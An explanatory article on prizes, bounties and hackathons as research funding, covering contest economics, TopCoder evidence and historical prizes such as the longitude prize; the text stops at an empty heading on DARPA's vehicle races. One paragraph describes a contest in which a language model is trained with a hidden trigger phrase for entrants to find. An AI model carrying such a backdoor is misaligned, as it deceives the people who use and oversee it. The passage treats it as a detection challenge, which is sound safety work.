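# Prizes, bounties and hackathons in AI research and AI safety

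## What prizes, bounties and hackathons are

Prizes, bounties and hackathons are ways of getting research done without first choosing who will do it. Most research money instead goes to scientists before they begin the work, after a committee has chosen their proposals. The organiser of a prize or a bounty publishes a problem and pays whoever solves it. The organiser of a hackathon gathers people for a day or a weekend to build something on a given theme. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have run contests since at least the 1990s, and people in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, began doing so more recently.

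### Push and pull funding

Economists call funding "push" when the money comes before the work and "pull" when it comes only after a result. Sayed and Snyder (2026), in *Push and Pull Funding for Social Innovation*, give the example of a university laboratory with a grant to test a new use for an old drug. This is push funding because the laboratory keeps the grant whatever the trial shows. With pull funding, the funder would instead promise a sum to the first laboratory to show that the drug works, and a laboratory whose trial failed would receive nothing.

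*Innovation inducement prizes* (Williams, 2012) counts patents as pull funding alongside prizes, because an inventor profits from a patent only by inventing something that people will buy.

Push funders, such as grant-makers, have to decide who should get the money. Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022) point out in *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* that pull funders, such as prize-givers, don't have to decide that, or how the goal should be reached. But they do have to be able to describe the goal, which for a lot of research is harder than choosing whom to fund.

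### The formats

An inducement prize is a reward announced in advance for meeting a stated goal. The Ansari X Prize, won in 2004, promised $10 million to the first private team to launch a spacecraft able to carry three people to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. A recognition prize, such as a Nobel Prize, rewards work already done that was not aimed at a stated goal. Kudymowa and colleagues cite a count by the consultancy McKinsey of prizes worth at least $100,000, in which inducement prizes rose from 3 percent of the total value before 1991 to 78 percent by 2007.

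Inducement prizes also vary in ambition. Some, like the Ansari prize, require a breakthrough and years of commitment. Others set a small, well-defined problem that an entrant can often solve in limited time by adapting something that already exists. Most AI research contests are closer to the second kind.

A bounty is a standing offer to pay for each result of a stated kind. Many software companies, for example, run bug bounties that pay outsiders for each security flaw they report. Bounties usually have no closing date or ranking. People also use the word loosely for a one-off reward for a single feat, which is really an inducement prize.

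A hackathon is a short event, usually one to three days, at which teams build or test something and submit it. The word dates from 1999, when programmers working on the OpenBSD operating system used it for a gathering in Calgary. *The Future of Hackathon Research and Practice* (Falk, Nolte and colleagues, 2022) defines hackathons by their time limit and by participants' freedom to run their own projects. It treats prizes as an extra, because most people come to work on a project that interests them. It also considers it acceptable for a team to finish with nothing, which a prize-giver would not. A hackathon therefore fits the push and pull scheme badly. The organiser pays in advance for the room, the food and perhaps the computing, the participants give their time, and any prize money at the end is usually a small part of the exchange.

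### How a contest runs, and who carries the risk

All of these schemes follow roughly the same steps. Someone specifies a target, people decide whether to enter, entrants do the work, the organiser checks the results and pays, and the results are then used or forgotten. A grant has similar steps, but different people bear the risk of failure.

Specifying the target of a contest can take months. The sample timetable in *Challenge design roadmap* (2024), a guide to designing machine-learning contests, allows seven months for preparing data, rules and example solutions before a four-month contest. The sponsor bears the risk of getting the target wrong. In 1994 the Rockefeller Foundation offered $1 million for a cheap, fast test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia. Among other requirements, the test had to be 99 percent accurate, cost less than 25 cents and give results that a health worker with a primary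 education could read after two hours of training. Nobody claimed the money, and one explanation that Williams cites is that the foundation set too many conditions. Changing the target partway through a contest harms everyone already working towards it, whereas a grantee whose plan proves wrong can often agree a new one with the funder. *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026), a literature review by Challenge Works, which itself runs prizes, recommends leaving some room for surprises but rarely changing the rules, since entrants who lose faith in them may drop out.

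With a grant, a committee chooses the researchers and risks choosing badly. In a contest, people decide for themselves whether to enter, and they know more about their own costs and chances than a committee can. The sponsor's risk is that nobody suitable enters. However, Sayed and Snyder note that pull funding may shut out teams without cash up front. Williams reports a similar worry that academics may be able to pursue a prize only if another source already funds their research.

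Grants and contests differ most while the work is being done. A funder pays a grantee's salary even if the project fails, whereas a contest entrant who fails has lost their time and what they spent on equipment and computing, and the sponsor has lost very little. Teams competing for the $10 million Ansari prize spent more than $100 million in total. Challenge Works presents this as leverage, with each dollar from the funder drawing in ten from other people. The losing teams got no prize money for their share of that spending, though some may have gained experience, reputation or investors.

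Checking matters more in a contest than under a grant, because payment depends on it. If the check is too loose, the sponsor pays for something worthless, and if it is too strict or too vague, someone who solved the problem gets nothing. Whether a sponsor can end up paying for failure also depends on the payment rule. Under a first-past-the-post rule, the sponsor pays nothing until someone meets the target. When the money goes to the best entry by a deadline, somebody wins even if the best entry is poor, unless the organiser has set a minimum standard.

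A prize can also shift the remaining risk, that nobody wants the result, onto the inventor. In 1992 a group of American electric utilities offered $30 million for an energy-efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool won on the technical specifications in 1993, but most of the money depended on selling at least 250,000 refrigerators by 1997. Sales fell short, and Whirlpool never got the prize. Without such a condition, the sponsor can end up owning a result it has no use for, as a grant-maker can. A hackathon often leaves little to own, since most teams stop updating their code within days, according to *Hackathon*, an overview from IEEE, the engineers' professional body.

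### What makes a component well-defined

Prizes, bounties and hackathons suit some research, particularly work on well-defined components of a larger problem. A component is well defined if the organiser can state in advance what would count as success, and if checking a proposed solution takes much less work than finding one.

Both tests have practical reasons. Entrants spend their own money, so they need to know beforehand what will earn it back. The organiser has to check the losing entries as well as the winning one. If 200 teams enter and each check takes an expert a day, checking takes most of a working year.

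The idea is older than AI contests. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) begins its list of features of well-structured problems with a similar pair of conditions: a definite criterion for testing any solution, and a process a machine could use to apply it. Simon added that the process must need only a practicable amount of computation. In chess, for example, the best move is well defined in principle, but working it out for certain is usually far beyond any computer, so a chess program has to use an approximate measure of how good a position is. A problem can also be easy to check but hard to specify. Most people can see whether a photograph contains a bus, but few could write down a rule for it.

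A faster algorithm meets both conditions. The organiser can ask for a program that gives the same answers as an existing one in half the time on a specified machine. Finding such a program may take months, but the organiser can check it by running it. Mochen Yang makes the same point about code in general in *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026), but cautions that automatic tests verify a large system only "to an extent", since a program can pass every test and still fail on a case that nobody tried. Where that matters, the organiser can require a mathematical proof of correctness that a computer can check.

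A hidden trigger in a model is also hard to find but easy to check. Suppose an organiser trains a language model to behave normally unless its input contains a secret phrase, then publishes the model and challenges people to find the phrase. The search is hard because the number of possible phrases is enormous. The organiser can check an answer by comparing it with the phrase on file, or by typing it in and watching what the model does. This works because the organiser planted the trigger. If nobody had deliberately tampered with the model, an entrant could still demonstrate a trigger by using it, but no one could easily confirm that there were none left.

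The question "is this training method safe?" fails the first test because nobody can list in advance all the situations in which a model must behave well, or say exactly what behaving well would mean in each. It fails the second because the direct check would be to release a powerful model and see whether it does harm. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. It calls a task crisp if experts can verify success and reliably agree on it, and fuzzy if it has no clear criteria. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that alignment research is unusually full of fuzzy tasks because researchers cannot safely observe what they care about. Researchers have to use proxies instead, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how informative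 those proxies are.

An organiser could turn the safety question into a contest by choosing one of those proxies. "Halve the rate at which this model gives false answers on this set of questions" passes both tests. But a winning entry would not settle whether the method is safe, and judging how much it helps to settle that would be as fuzzy as before. Simon suggested that there are hardly any naturally well-structured problems, only messy ones that someone has prepared for a solver. If he is right, the main question for a contest organiser is how much of the original problem remains after that preparation.

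Tasks also differ by degree in how hard they are to evaluate, and Joe Carlsmith ranks them this way in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. Tasks that aim to increase a number are the easiest to evaluate. Ordinary experimental science is harder, though people have a decent record of judging it. Conceptual work, where the main check is human thought, is probably the hardest.

### Scores, judges and hidden tests

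A scored contest ranks entries by a formula or an automatic test. In machine learning, where programs learn from examples, such a contest usually has four parts, which Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) list in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*: a stated problem, a set of competitors, public data to train on, and a scoring method that uses a private test set. Entrants never see the cases in the test set, because otherwise a program could score perfectly by memorising the answers.

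Most scored contests also have a public leaderboard, a ranking that entrants can watch while the contest runs. It shows entrants how they are doing and keeps them interested, but it also reveals information about the test cases. A team that submits a hundred slightly different versions and keeps the one that scores best is partly fitting its entry to the quirks of those cases. This is called overfitting, which means tuning an entry to particular cases so that it scores better on them than on new ones.

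The standard defence is to keep a separate set of cases for the final ranking. In the *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020), a contest to predict how well neural networks would perform on data they were not trained on, the organisers ran the public leaderboard on two tasks and used four others to choose the winners. The organisers of the ARC Prize (2025), a contest for programs that solve visual puzzles, set a target of 85 percent on a private set of puzzles. They reported live scores on a different set and planned to compute the final results on the private set once, after entries closed.

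In a judged prize, a panel ranks the entries by its own opinion. Most hackathons work this way, with judges weighing things like a live demonstration, originality and technical difficulty. Judges can reward a good idea that no formula anticipated, so a judged prize can work for problems that fail the two tests above. But the organiser needs a lot of expert time, and entrants have to guess what the experts will like.

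### A short history

Accounts of prizes usually start with the Longitude Act of 1714, in which Britain offered up to £20,000 for a way of finding longitude at sea (Royal Museums Greenwich, 2016). Prizes became less common in the early twentieth century as patents and research grants took over, then returned from the 1990s. By then machine-learning researchers had their own version. In 1986 DARPA, the American military's research agency, adopted shared data and hidden tests for machine-translation research, and it later ran races for driverless vehicles. The KDD Cup began in 1997, and Howard's *Lessons from 25 years of machine learning competitions* calls it the first big annual machine-learning competition. Escalante and Kruchinina's *Academic Competitions* (2023) continues the history with the $1 million Netflix Prize for better film recommendations, the founding of the contest platform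 Kaggle in 2009, and the ImageNet image-recognition contest, which ran from 2010 to 2017. Contests are now routine, and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2025) accepted 18 in one year. In November 2017 Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) launched the first AI Alignment Prize, which offered $5,000 for new ideas about alignment. The researcher Paul Christiano funded the prize and was its final judge.

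## How the chance of a reward turns into effort and results

How much work people put into a contest depends on how likely they think they are to win, which depends on how many others have entered and how hard those others are trying. In a simple economic model of this, a contest works like a raffle.

### The contest as a raffle

Suppose n people compete for a prize worth V, and each decides how much to spend on winning it, counting the value of their time as well as cash. Each person's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending, so someone who accounts for a tenth of it has a 10 percent chance. Economists call this a lottery contest, or a Tullock contest after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study lobbying.

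The rule fits one common kind of research, in which people try things more or less at random. Every experiment is then equally likely to turn out best, so someone who runs 30 of the 300 experiments has a 10 percent chance of running the winning one. Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, analysed this kind of research and derived the same formula for effort as the raffle gives.

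To derive the formula, take one entrant who spends x while the others together spend Y. The entrant's expected profit is the prize times the chance of winning, minus the spending:

V · x / (x + Y) − x

It is worth spending another dollar as long as that dollar raises expected winnings by more than a dollar. The extra winnings from a little more spending are V · Y / (x + Y)² per dollar, so the entrant stops where

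V · Y / (x + Y)² = 1

If all n entrants are alike, they all spend the same amount. Then Y is (n − 1)x and the total is nx, and putting these into the equation gives

x = (n − 1)V / n²

If each of n entrants spends (n − 1)V / n² competing for a prize worth V, together they spend (n − 1)V / n, which is always less than the prize. Each has a 1 in n chance of winning, so each entrant's expected winnings are V / n, leaving an expected gain of V / n² after subtracting the spending.

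With a prize of $100,000 and two entrants, each spends $25,000 and expects to gain $25,000. With ten entrants, each spends $9,000 and expects to gain $1,000. None of the ten can expect to gain more by changing their own spending. Spending $10,000 would raise an entrant's chance of winning from 10 percent to about 11 percent but reduce their expected gain to $989. Spending $8,000 would also reduce it to $989.

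### Who can afford to enter

In the ten-person contest, nine people lose $9,000 each. The expected gain of $1,000 is an average over many contests, and a person might have to enter a lot of them to see it. Someone who entered ten would spend $90,000 and still have a 35 percent chance of winning nothing. The model is also based on people caring only about the average, but most people would pay something to avoid this risk. A contest like this therefore suits people with a salary from elsewhere, students with free time, and companies that can spread their losses.

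Fixed costs also limit entry. Suppose everyone has to spend $1,000 before they can start, perhaps on equipment or on learning the rules. With ten entrants, this uses up the whole expected gain, so an eleventh would lose money on average. In general, if the fixed cost is F, the contest has room for at most √(V / F) entrants, a limit that Terwiesch and Xu derive for trial-and-error research. Doubling the number of entrants therefore takes a prize four times as large or a fixed cost a quarter of the size. An organiser who wants more entrants may do better to give out example code and free computing than to add to the prize.

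Small differences in running costs matter more when a contest has more entrants. If nine equal entrants are already competing for the $100,000, they spend $88,889 between them, and a newcomer's first dollar of effort brings about $1.13 in expected winnings. A newcomer whose work costs an eighth more than the others', perhaps because they have to rent computing that their rivals already own, would therefore not profit from entering. Against only two rivals, they could profit even if their costs were nearly double their rivals'.

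### The organiser needs only the best entry

Each entrant does less as the number of entrants grows. A company running a sales contest should therefore want few entrants, because it earns money from everybody's sales. The organiser of a research contest can usually throw away everything except the best entry, so the drop in each entrant's effort matters less. As Terwiesch and Xu put it, a research department would rather have one outstanding idea and 100 bad ones than 101 good ones.

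The best of a large group of entries tends to beat the best of a small one, even when the two groups are equally good on average. If the quality of entries follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best of 10 will be, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, where a standard deviation measures how widely the entries vary. The best of 100 will be 2.51 above the mean. The gains then slow, and the best of 1,000 will be 3.24 above it.

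For the $100,000 prize, the two effects compare as follows:

| Entrants | Each spends | All spend | Each expects to gain | Expected best entry (standard deviations above average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 | 0.56 |
| 10 | $9,000 | $90,000 | $1,000 | 1.54 |
| 100 | $990 | $99,000 | $10 | 2.51 |

Whether the organiser should limit the number of entrants depends on how much the entries vary. Suppose ten people spending $9,000 each would score 60 points on average, and 100 people spending $990 each would average 50. On a routine problem, where most people do about equally well, the standard deviation might be 2 points. The best of the ten would then score about 63 and the best of the hundred about 55, so the organiser should keep the contest small. On a problem that nobody knows how to approach, it might be 15 points. The best of the ten would then score about 83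 and the best of the hundred about 88, so the organiser should let everyone in.

This only works if the entries are reasonably independent. If everybody starts from the same published method, their entries tend to succeed or fail together. With a correlation of 0.75 between any two entries, the best of 100 is only 1.25 standard deviations above the average, which is worse than the best of 10 independent entries. So an organiser who wants to benefit from having many entrants needs people who will try different things.

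### Which problems suit open entry

Before 2008, most economists who had studied research contests advised organisers to restrict entry, in some cases to two competitors. Terwiesch and Xu argued that the right number depends on the kind of problem.

On some problems, such as adapting a manufacturing process to a new site, people can predict how well their work will turn out, and the result depends on skill and effort. Opening a contest on such a problem makes an exceptional expert more likely to enter, but Terwiesch and Xu thought it would also make every entrant work less. They concluded that open entry was worthwhile only if skill varied enough compared with the return on effort. Körpeoğlu and Cho, in *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, found a mistake in this part of the analysis. In the corrected model, the most skilled people may work harder when more rivals enter, so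 open entry is worthwhile in more cases than Terwiesch and Xu had thought.

Design problems are different because entrants can't be sure what the sponsor wants. If a company asks for a new child-proof medicine container, each entrant is partly guessing what the company will like, and more entrants mean more guesses. Terwiesch and Xu found that for these problems, open entry is always best for a sponsor who cares only about the winning design.

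They reached the same conclusion for trial-and-error problems, where the goal is clear but nobody can tell whether an approach will work without trying it. This case matches the raffle. If an experiment costs $100 and the prize is $100,000, two entrants will run 500 experiments in total, ten will run 900, and a hundred will run 990. Each entrant runs fewer experiments as more people join, but the total keeps rising. It rises very slowly after the first ten entrants, so an organiser loses little by limiting the contest to ten.

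Trial and error is also where a sponsor has the least reason to hold a contest. An experiment is worth the same whoever runs it, so a sponsor who can run experiments as cheaply as outsiders should run them itself. An AI laboratory with plenty of computing power would gain nothing by paying outsiders to try random settings for a training run, but it might gain a lot by asking them for approaches its own staff wouldn't think of.

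The best number of entrants also depends on the cost of handling each one. Terwiesch and Xu assume that a sponsor pays a fixed amount to recruit each entrant. For trial-and-error problems, the best number is then roughly the square root of the ratio of the prize to that amount. With a $100,000 prize, the sponsor should want about 10 entrants if each costs $1,000 to recruit, and about 100 if each costs $10. The cost of checking each entry can go into the same formula, which helps to explain why contests with automatic scoring can accept everyone, while those that need an expert to read each entry may have to be more selective.

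None of this applies to complex problems whose parts interact in ill-defined ways, which Terwiesch and Xu exclude because the entrants would need too much coordination. In their model, a sponsor who chooses the best prize for a skill-based or trial-and-error problem spends as much as it would have spent doing the work itself, but gets a better solution.

### Tests on TopCoder

These ideas are hard to test on big prizes because nobody runs the same one twice with different numbers of entrants. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) instead studied TopCoder, a company that has run online programming contests since 2001. Several hundred programmers log in for each of its regular algorithm contests, and TopCoder divides them into rooms of up to 20 people. Everyone has 75 minutes for the same three problems. An automatic test suite checks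 the programs, faster solutions earn more points, and people compete mainly against the others in their room.

The rooms differ in size because the number of sign-ups rarely divides evenly by 20 and some people don't show up. These reasons have little to do with who is in each room, so the researchers could compare programmers working on the same problem at the same time against more or fewer rivals. They had 9,661 results, one for each room and problem, covering 645 problems between 2001 and 2007, and adjusted for the skill of the people in each room.

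Each extra rival lowered a room's average score, typically 283, by about 4.6 points. The winning score fell by only 0.9 points, too little to distinguish from zero. So people seemed to try less hard in bigger rooms, but the extra attempts roughly made up for this in the winning score.

The researchers then separated routine problems from uncertain ones using TopCoder's labels, which list the kinds of knowledge a problem needs, such as geometry or graph theory. About half the problems have a single label, and these can usually be solved by a standard method. One of them, about stacking playing cards so that they stick out over the edge of a table, drew 264 submissions, of which 82 percent were correct. Another problem, about basketball tactics, combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it.

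Each extra rival lowered the winning score by about 5.5 points on the single-label problems but raised it by about 2.2 points on problems with several labels. This difference was statistically significant and is what the best-of-n argument predicts.

The effects were small, however. Five more rivals would add about 11 points to the winning score on an uncertain problem, and problems are typically worth 250 to 1,000 points. Nearly all the rooms had between 15 and 20 people, so the results can't show whether a contest should have 20 entrants or 2,000. The programmers also had only 75 minutes and could vary little except how hard they concentrated. In a four-month contest, people can also give up partway or rent more computers.

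### How strong and weak entrants respond

An average can hide how the people an organiser cares about most respond to competition. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) examines individual programmers in 755 TopCoder contests with cash prizes from 2005 to 2007. TopCoder assigned programmers to rooms at random in this period and gave each a skill rating based on past results, so the researchers could see how 2,775 people of different abilities responded to extra rivals.

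The weakest programmers were expected to respond very little to more competitors, because they had almost no chance of winning anyway. Those in the middle were expected to ease off as their chances fell, while the strongest were expected to try harder. Körpeoğlu and Cho explain that a bigger field makes a good runner-up more likely, so a favourite who could have won with less effort has to work harder to win.

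The results followed this pattern. When a room grew from 17 people to 19, the scores of the weakest programmers hardly changed, those in the middle did worse, and the very best did better. Only about 5 percent of the observations came from programmers at skill levels where extra competition helped. But these programmers are the most likely to win, so adding competitors could lower average effort while improving the winning entry.

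The size of that improvement is much less certain than its direction. The researchers fitted a model to the data and used it to simulate larger and smaller rooms. In the simulation, going from 14 people to 25 lowered the average score by 41 points but raised the top score by 386. That is about 35 points for each person added, whereas the 2011 study by Boudreau and colleagues found almost no change in the winning scores that TopCoder recorded. The two studies used different samples, and the later one added up the scores on three problems, but this doesn't seem enough to explain the gap. The simulation also covers room sizes that don't appear in the data.

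An organiser can also sort people by ability. TopCoder runs separate divisions for stronger and weaker programmers, and in the simulations, adding more divisions raised scores near the top of each new group, where people now had a real chance of winning, but lowered scores at the bottom, where people no longer had anyone below them to stay ahead of. Terwiesch and Xu suggest holding a first round that takes little work and is open to everyone, then a second round for a few of the best. The organiser would use the first round to find promising people, who would then each have a good enough chance of winning the second to justify serious work.

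### Entrants from distant fields

If a crowd is useful because its members try different things, people from other fields should be especially useful. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010) studied this on InnoCentive, a website where companies post scientific problems and offer rewards, which were typically $10,000 to $50,000 at the time. They found that people were more likely to solve a problem the further it lay from their own field, according to Boudreau and colleagues. An earlier study of 166 InnoCentive problems, which Terwiesch and Xu cite, found that problems were more likely to be solved if they attracted specialists with a variety of scientific interests.

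This doesn't mean a random chemist will beat biologists at biology, because people on InnoCentive choose which problems to work on. A chemist probably bothers with a biology problem only after spotting something familiar in it. The companies had also often tried the obvious methods before posting a problem, which would leave insiders with less to add.

*Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems* (Lakhani et al., 2013) describes a two-week contest, with $6,000 in prizes, in which TopCoder's programmers tried to improve software for analysing the genes of the immune system. Most of them had no background in biology, and they might not have been able to help if the organisers had not first rewritten the problem in general computing terms. The best program was more accurate than a standard tool from the US National Institutes of Health and about a thousand times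 faster.

### Sharing work and showing the ranking

Organisers also have to decide how much of each other's work entrants can see. If entrants have to publish their solutions while a contest is still running, others can build on them, but there is less incentive to be the one who finds something new.

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) tested this on the same immune-gene problem in *Open disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*. They randomly assigned programmers to share solutions either during the contest or only at the end. Those who shared during the contest participated less and put in less effort, but they reached better solutions by improving on the ones they could see. They also explored fewer approaches, because many of them adopted ones that were already doing well.

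Early sharing therefore seems to suit a problem where someone has already found a good approach and the remaining work is to refine it. If nobody knows which approach is right, the organiser may prefer to keep entries secret at first, because sharing makes them more alike and so reduces the benefit of having many. An organiser could also run a secret first stage followed by an open one.

A public leaderboard reveals much less than shared solutions do, but it could still discourage competitors who have fallen far behind. Lemus and Marshall (2021), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, examined this with data from the contest platform Kaggle and an experiment with student competitions. They found that on average a leaderboard increased the number of submissions and raised the best score, apparently because it encouraged some competitors more than it discouraged others.

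### One prize or several

In the raffle model, the whole prize goes to one winner. Terwiesch and Xu found that this is the best way to divide a fixed sum on design and trial-and-error problems if the entrants are equally skilled and don't mind risk. In that case, an extra dollar on the first prize gives people more reason to work than an extra dollar on the second. When skill differs, a second prize may be worth offering, because people who are unlikely to come first might still work for it.

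Other assumptions lead to the opposite advice. *Turning up the heat* (Fang, Noe and Strack, 2020) models equal contestants who find each extra unit of effort harder than the last. In this model, making the prizes more unequal always reduces effort, and so does adding contestants. In Terwiesch and Xu's model, each unit of effort is equally hard, and luck helps to decide the winner. Organisers usually don't know which model better describes their contest.

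Kudymowa and colleagues found no payment scheme that was clearly best in the studies they reviewed. They thought a single prize might work better in a one-off contest, and several prizes in a series of contests. That seems sensible, since the organiser of a series needs the losers to come back.

A sponsor can also tie the size of the prize to the quality of the winning entry, for instance by paying a share of the profits. This gives entrants a reason to improve an entry that is already likely to win. Terwiesch and Xu found that such prizes work better than fixed ones for design and trial-and-error problems, but that the advantage shrinks as the number of entrants grows and is small in large contests.

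### Money and prestige

In the raffle model, entrants never spend more in total than the prize is worth. The teams competing for the $10 million Ansari X Prize spent a total of $100 million. If the model is right, winning must have been worth more than $100 million to them, and most of that value wasn't the prize money. Challenge Works suggests that teams in such contests often want a mark of quality that helps them attract investors and future work.

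Entrants may also have spent too much. Boudreau and colleagues note that in laboratory experiments on similar contests, where players compete for a known sum and everyone pays what they bid, the bids often total far more than the prize is worth. Overconfidence could cause the same overspending outside the laboratory. The sponsor benefits from the extra work in either case, but people whose entry was a mistake are less likely to enter again.

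TopCoder offers better evidence that people will compete seriously even when there is no money to win. Only about a third of the contests in the 2011 study paid cash, and the company's executives told Boudreau and colleagues that performance was much the same with or without it. Extra rivals also lowered average scores by a similar amount in the unpaid contests. However, TopCoder didn't assign the cash at random, so the comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of money.

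The 2015 study by Boudreau and colleagues used programmers' behavior to estimate how much they valued each place. Only the top two in each room won cash, and the winners received $110 on average. Yet the programmers' scores fitted a model in which tenth place was worth 37 percent as much as first. They probably cared about their public ratings, which companies such as Google and Microsoft used when hiring.

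Kudymowa and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their wider review, which found that the size of a cash prize was only weakly related to innovation and that prestigious medals seemed to motivate people more. They advise sponsors to put more effort into making a prize visible and less into offering a very large sum. That is harder for a new contest, which may have to rely on money at first. TopCoder's executives said that cash made little difference, particularly once programmers around the world had heard of the platform.

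## Evidence on whether prizes cause progress

A prize's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened with the prize and what would have happened without it. Many prizes have been won, but a sponsor can't tell from a win how large this effect was. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the prize, and estimating it is unusually hard for prizes.

Sponsors tend to choose problems that people already care about and that look solvable, so researchers would have solved some of them anyway. Suppose a funder offers prizes for 100 problems. Without a prize, researchers would have a 10 percent chance of solving each one in any given year, and the prizes double that chance. After five years the funder will have paid for about 67 solutions. Researchers would have found about 41 of these without the prizes, so the prizes account for only 26. Even without the prizes, researchers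 would have found many of those 26 a few years later.

People also forget the prizes that fail. From 2007 the Google Lunar X Prize offered $20 million to the first private team to land a working rover on the Moon. It ended in 2018 without a winner and is much less famous than the Ansari X Prize. Anyone who judges prizes by the ones they have heard of will probably overrate them. Even when a prize causes a solution, the winners might otherwise have spent the time on something just as useful.

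Few researchers have overcome these problems. Kudymowa and colleagues cite a 2021 review by Sigurdson, who found no rigorous statistical study of how any large modern inducement prize affected innovation beyond the winning solution. They concluded with medium confidence that prizes can spur innovation, based mostly on two case studies and four studies with convincing comparison groups.

### Farm machinery, medals and scientific topics

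*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) comes closest to measuring the effect of an inducement prize. The Royal Agricultural Society of England offered medals and cash for better farm machinery at its annual shows. The researchers compared nearly 2,000 awards and 15,000 entries from 1839 to 1939 with patents for the same kinds of machine.

For part of the period, the Society chose its prize categories by strict rotation, so the choice in a given year had nothing to do with which inventions were fashionable. Without rotation, this comparison would be misleading, because the Society might have offered prizes for ploughs just when inventors were getting interested in them.

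The prizes attracted many more entries. They were also associated with better patents in the same category at around the same time, and this association was clearest under the rotation. The researchers concluded that inventors weren't simply switching from other work. Medals mattered more than cash, perhaps because a manufacturer could advertise a medal for years.

But the rotation made the prizes predictable, so a manufacturer who knew that ploughs were coming up could hold back a finished design and patent it just before the show. This would look like a burst of invention in the data. Judges could also test farm machinery in a field, so the study is better evidence about prizes for well-defined components than about prizes for research in general.

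Moser and Nicholas (2013), in *Prizes, Publicity and Patents*, studied the Crystal Palace Exhibition of 1851 in London, where juries gave medals to the best exhibits. They compared later American patenting in technologies that won medals with patenting in technologies that were exhibited but did not win. Patenting rose by about 40 percent more in the winning technologies. The researchers thought publicity was the main reason, since medals drew other inventors' attention to those technologies. But the juries tried to pick the most promising inventions, and if they had any skill at this, some of the increase would have happened without medals.

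Nicholas (2013) found something similar in Japan, where organisers of local competitions awarded more than a million prizes, most of which carried no money, in the decades around 1900. Patenting increased in the prefectures that held competitions, especially the less developed ones, and in neighbouring prefectures.

The largest study of modern science, *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021), examined more than 11,000 research topics in 19 disciplines. It matched each topic whose researchers had won a prize with others that had been growing in much the same way until then. In the five to ten years after the prize, the winning topics produced 40 percent more papers than the matched ones, received 33 percent more citations and attracted 37 percent more newcomers. Differences in research funding didn't explain the gap. Prize money did seem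 to help in this study, since topics grew more after prizes that came with cash.

Matching on past growth can't rule out that prize committees know which topics are about to grow quickly. It may also exaggerate the gain to science as a whole. When a scientist leaves a matched topic for a winning one, the winning topic grows and the matched topic shrinks, so the comparison counts the move twice. Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart (2018), whose work Kudymowa and colleagues also review, found signs that a prize can draw attention away from other scientists working on related topics.

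The studies of 1851, Japan and modern science are all about recognition prizes. They are good evidence that a prize can direct attention, but weaker evidence that a sponsor can name an unsolved problem and pay to have it solved.

### Khan's case against prizes

The economic historian Zorina Khan thinks enthusiasts for prizes have misread the historical record. In *Inventing Ideas* (2020) and earlier papers, Khan compared prizes with patents in Britain, France and the United States from the eighteenth century onwards. Committees award prizes, while a patent's income depends on customers. Khan found that the committees often chose badly. They favoured well-connected people, and in Britain an elite education improved an inventor's chances even when it had little to do with the invention. Sponsors and winners used the awards as advertising. Inventors of the most valuable things had little reason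 to enter, because they could earn far more in the market than from any prize. Khan credits patents, not prizes, with much of America's economic rise.

One reply is that some prize-givers deliberately supported work that patents didn't encourage. Khan draws heavily on the records of the Society of Arts in London, which began offering prizes in the 1750s. For many years the Society refused to reward patented inventions, so lucrative inventions went elsewhere. In *Arts and Minds* (2020), a history of the Society, Anton Howes describes how it backed things that the market neglected, such as mechanical brushes that could replace the small boys who climbed chimneys to clean them.

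Kudymowa and colleagues also reply that every country now has patents, so a modern prize adds to them and doesn't have to outperform them. They think sponsors can avoid many of the failures Khan describes by designing prizes better.

Khan's evidence on favouritism applies mainly to judged prizes, since a well-connected entrant has no advantage on a hidden test set. But an automatic test doesn't stop the sponsor from asking for something nobody needs, which is Khan's other complaint.

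### The longitude prize

Khan and defenders of prizes both cite the longitude prize. The Longitude Act of 1714 offered its full £20,000 for a method accurate to within half a degree after a voyage to the West Indies. Sailors can find their longitude by comparing local time with the time at home, and half a degree corresponds to two minutes. So the problem was partly to build a clock that stayed accurate at sea.

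John Harrison, a carpenter who taught himself clockmaking, finished his first sea clock in 1735 and his fourth timekeeper, a large watch, in 1759. On a voyage to Barbados in 1764, the watch was wrong by about 39 seconds after nearly seven weeks, making it three times as accurate as the Longitude Act required.

Harrison still didn't get the full prize. The act also required the method to be "practicable and useful at sea", and the word "practicable" caused much more trouble than the numerical target. The Board of Longitude, which ran the competition, doubted that one watch that had taken years to make was enough. In 1765 Parliament changed the terms so that Harrison could have half the money for explaining how the watch worked, and the other half once other people could make copies. Parliament itself granted him most of the remainder in 1773, when he was 80, after he appealed to the king,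 but the Board never awarded him the prize.

The longitude prize is weaker evidence for pull funding, which pays for results, than it seems. The Board of Longitude gave John Harrison advances for more than twenty years, starting in 1737, so his funding was closer to a series of grants than to a prize. Burton and Nicholas (2017), in *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*, argue that the prize attracted important inventors and the advances paid for their research. Many of the inventors also took out patents, which the Longitude Act allowed.

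The marine clock might well have arrived at about the same time without Harrison. In France, Pierre Le Roy presented one in 1766 that was closer than Harrison's to the design later makers adopted. He wasn't working for the British prize, although the French Academy of Sciences offered its own.

### DARPA's vehicle races

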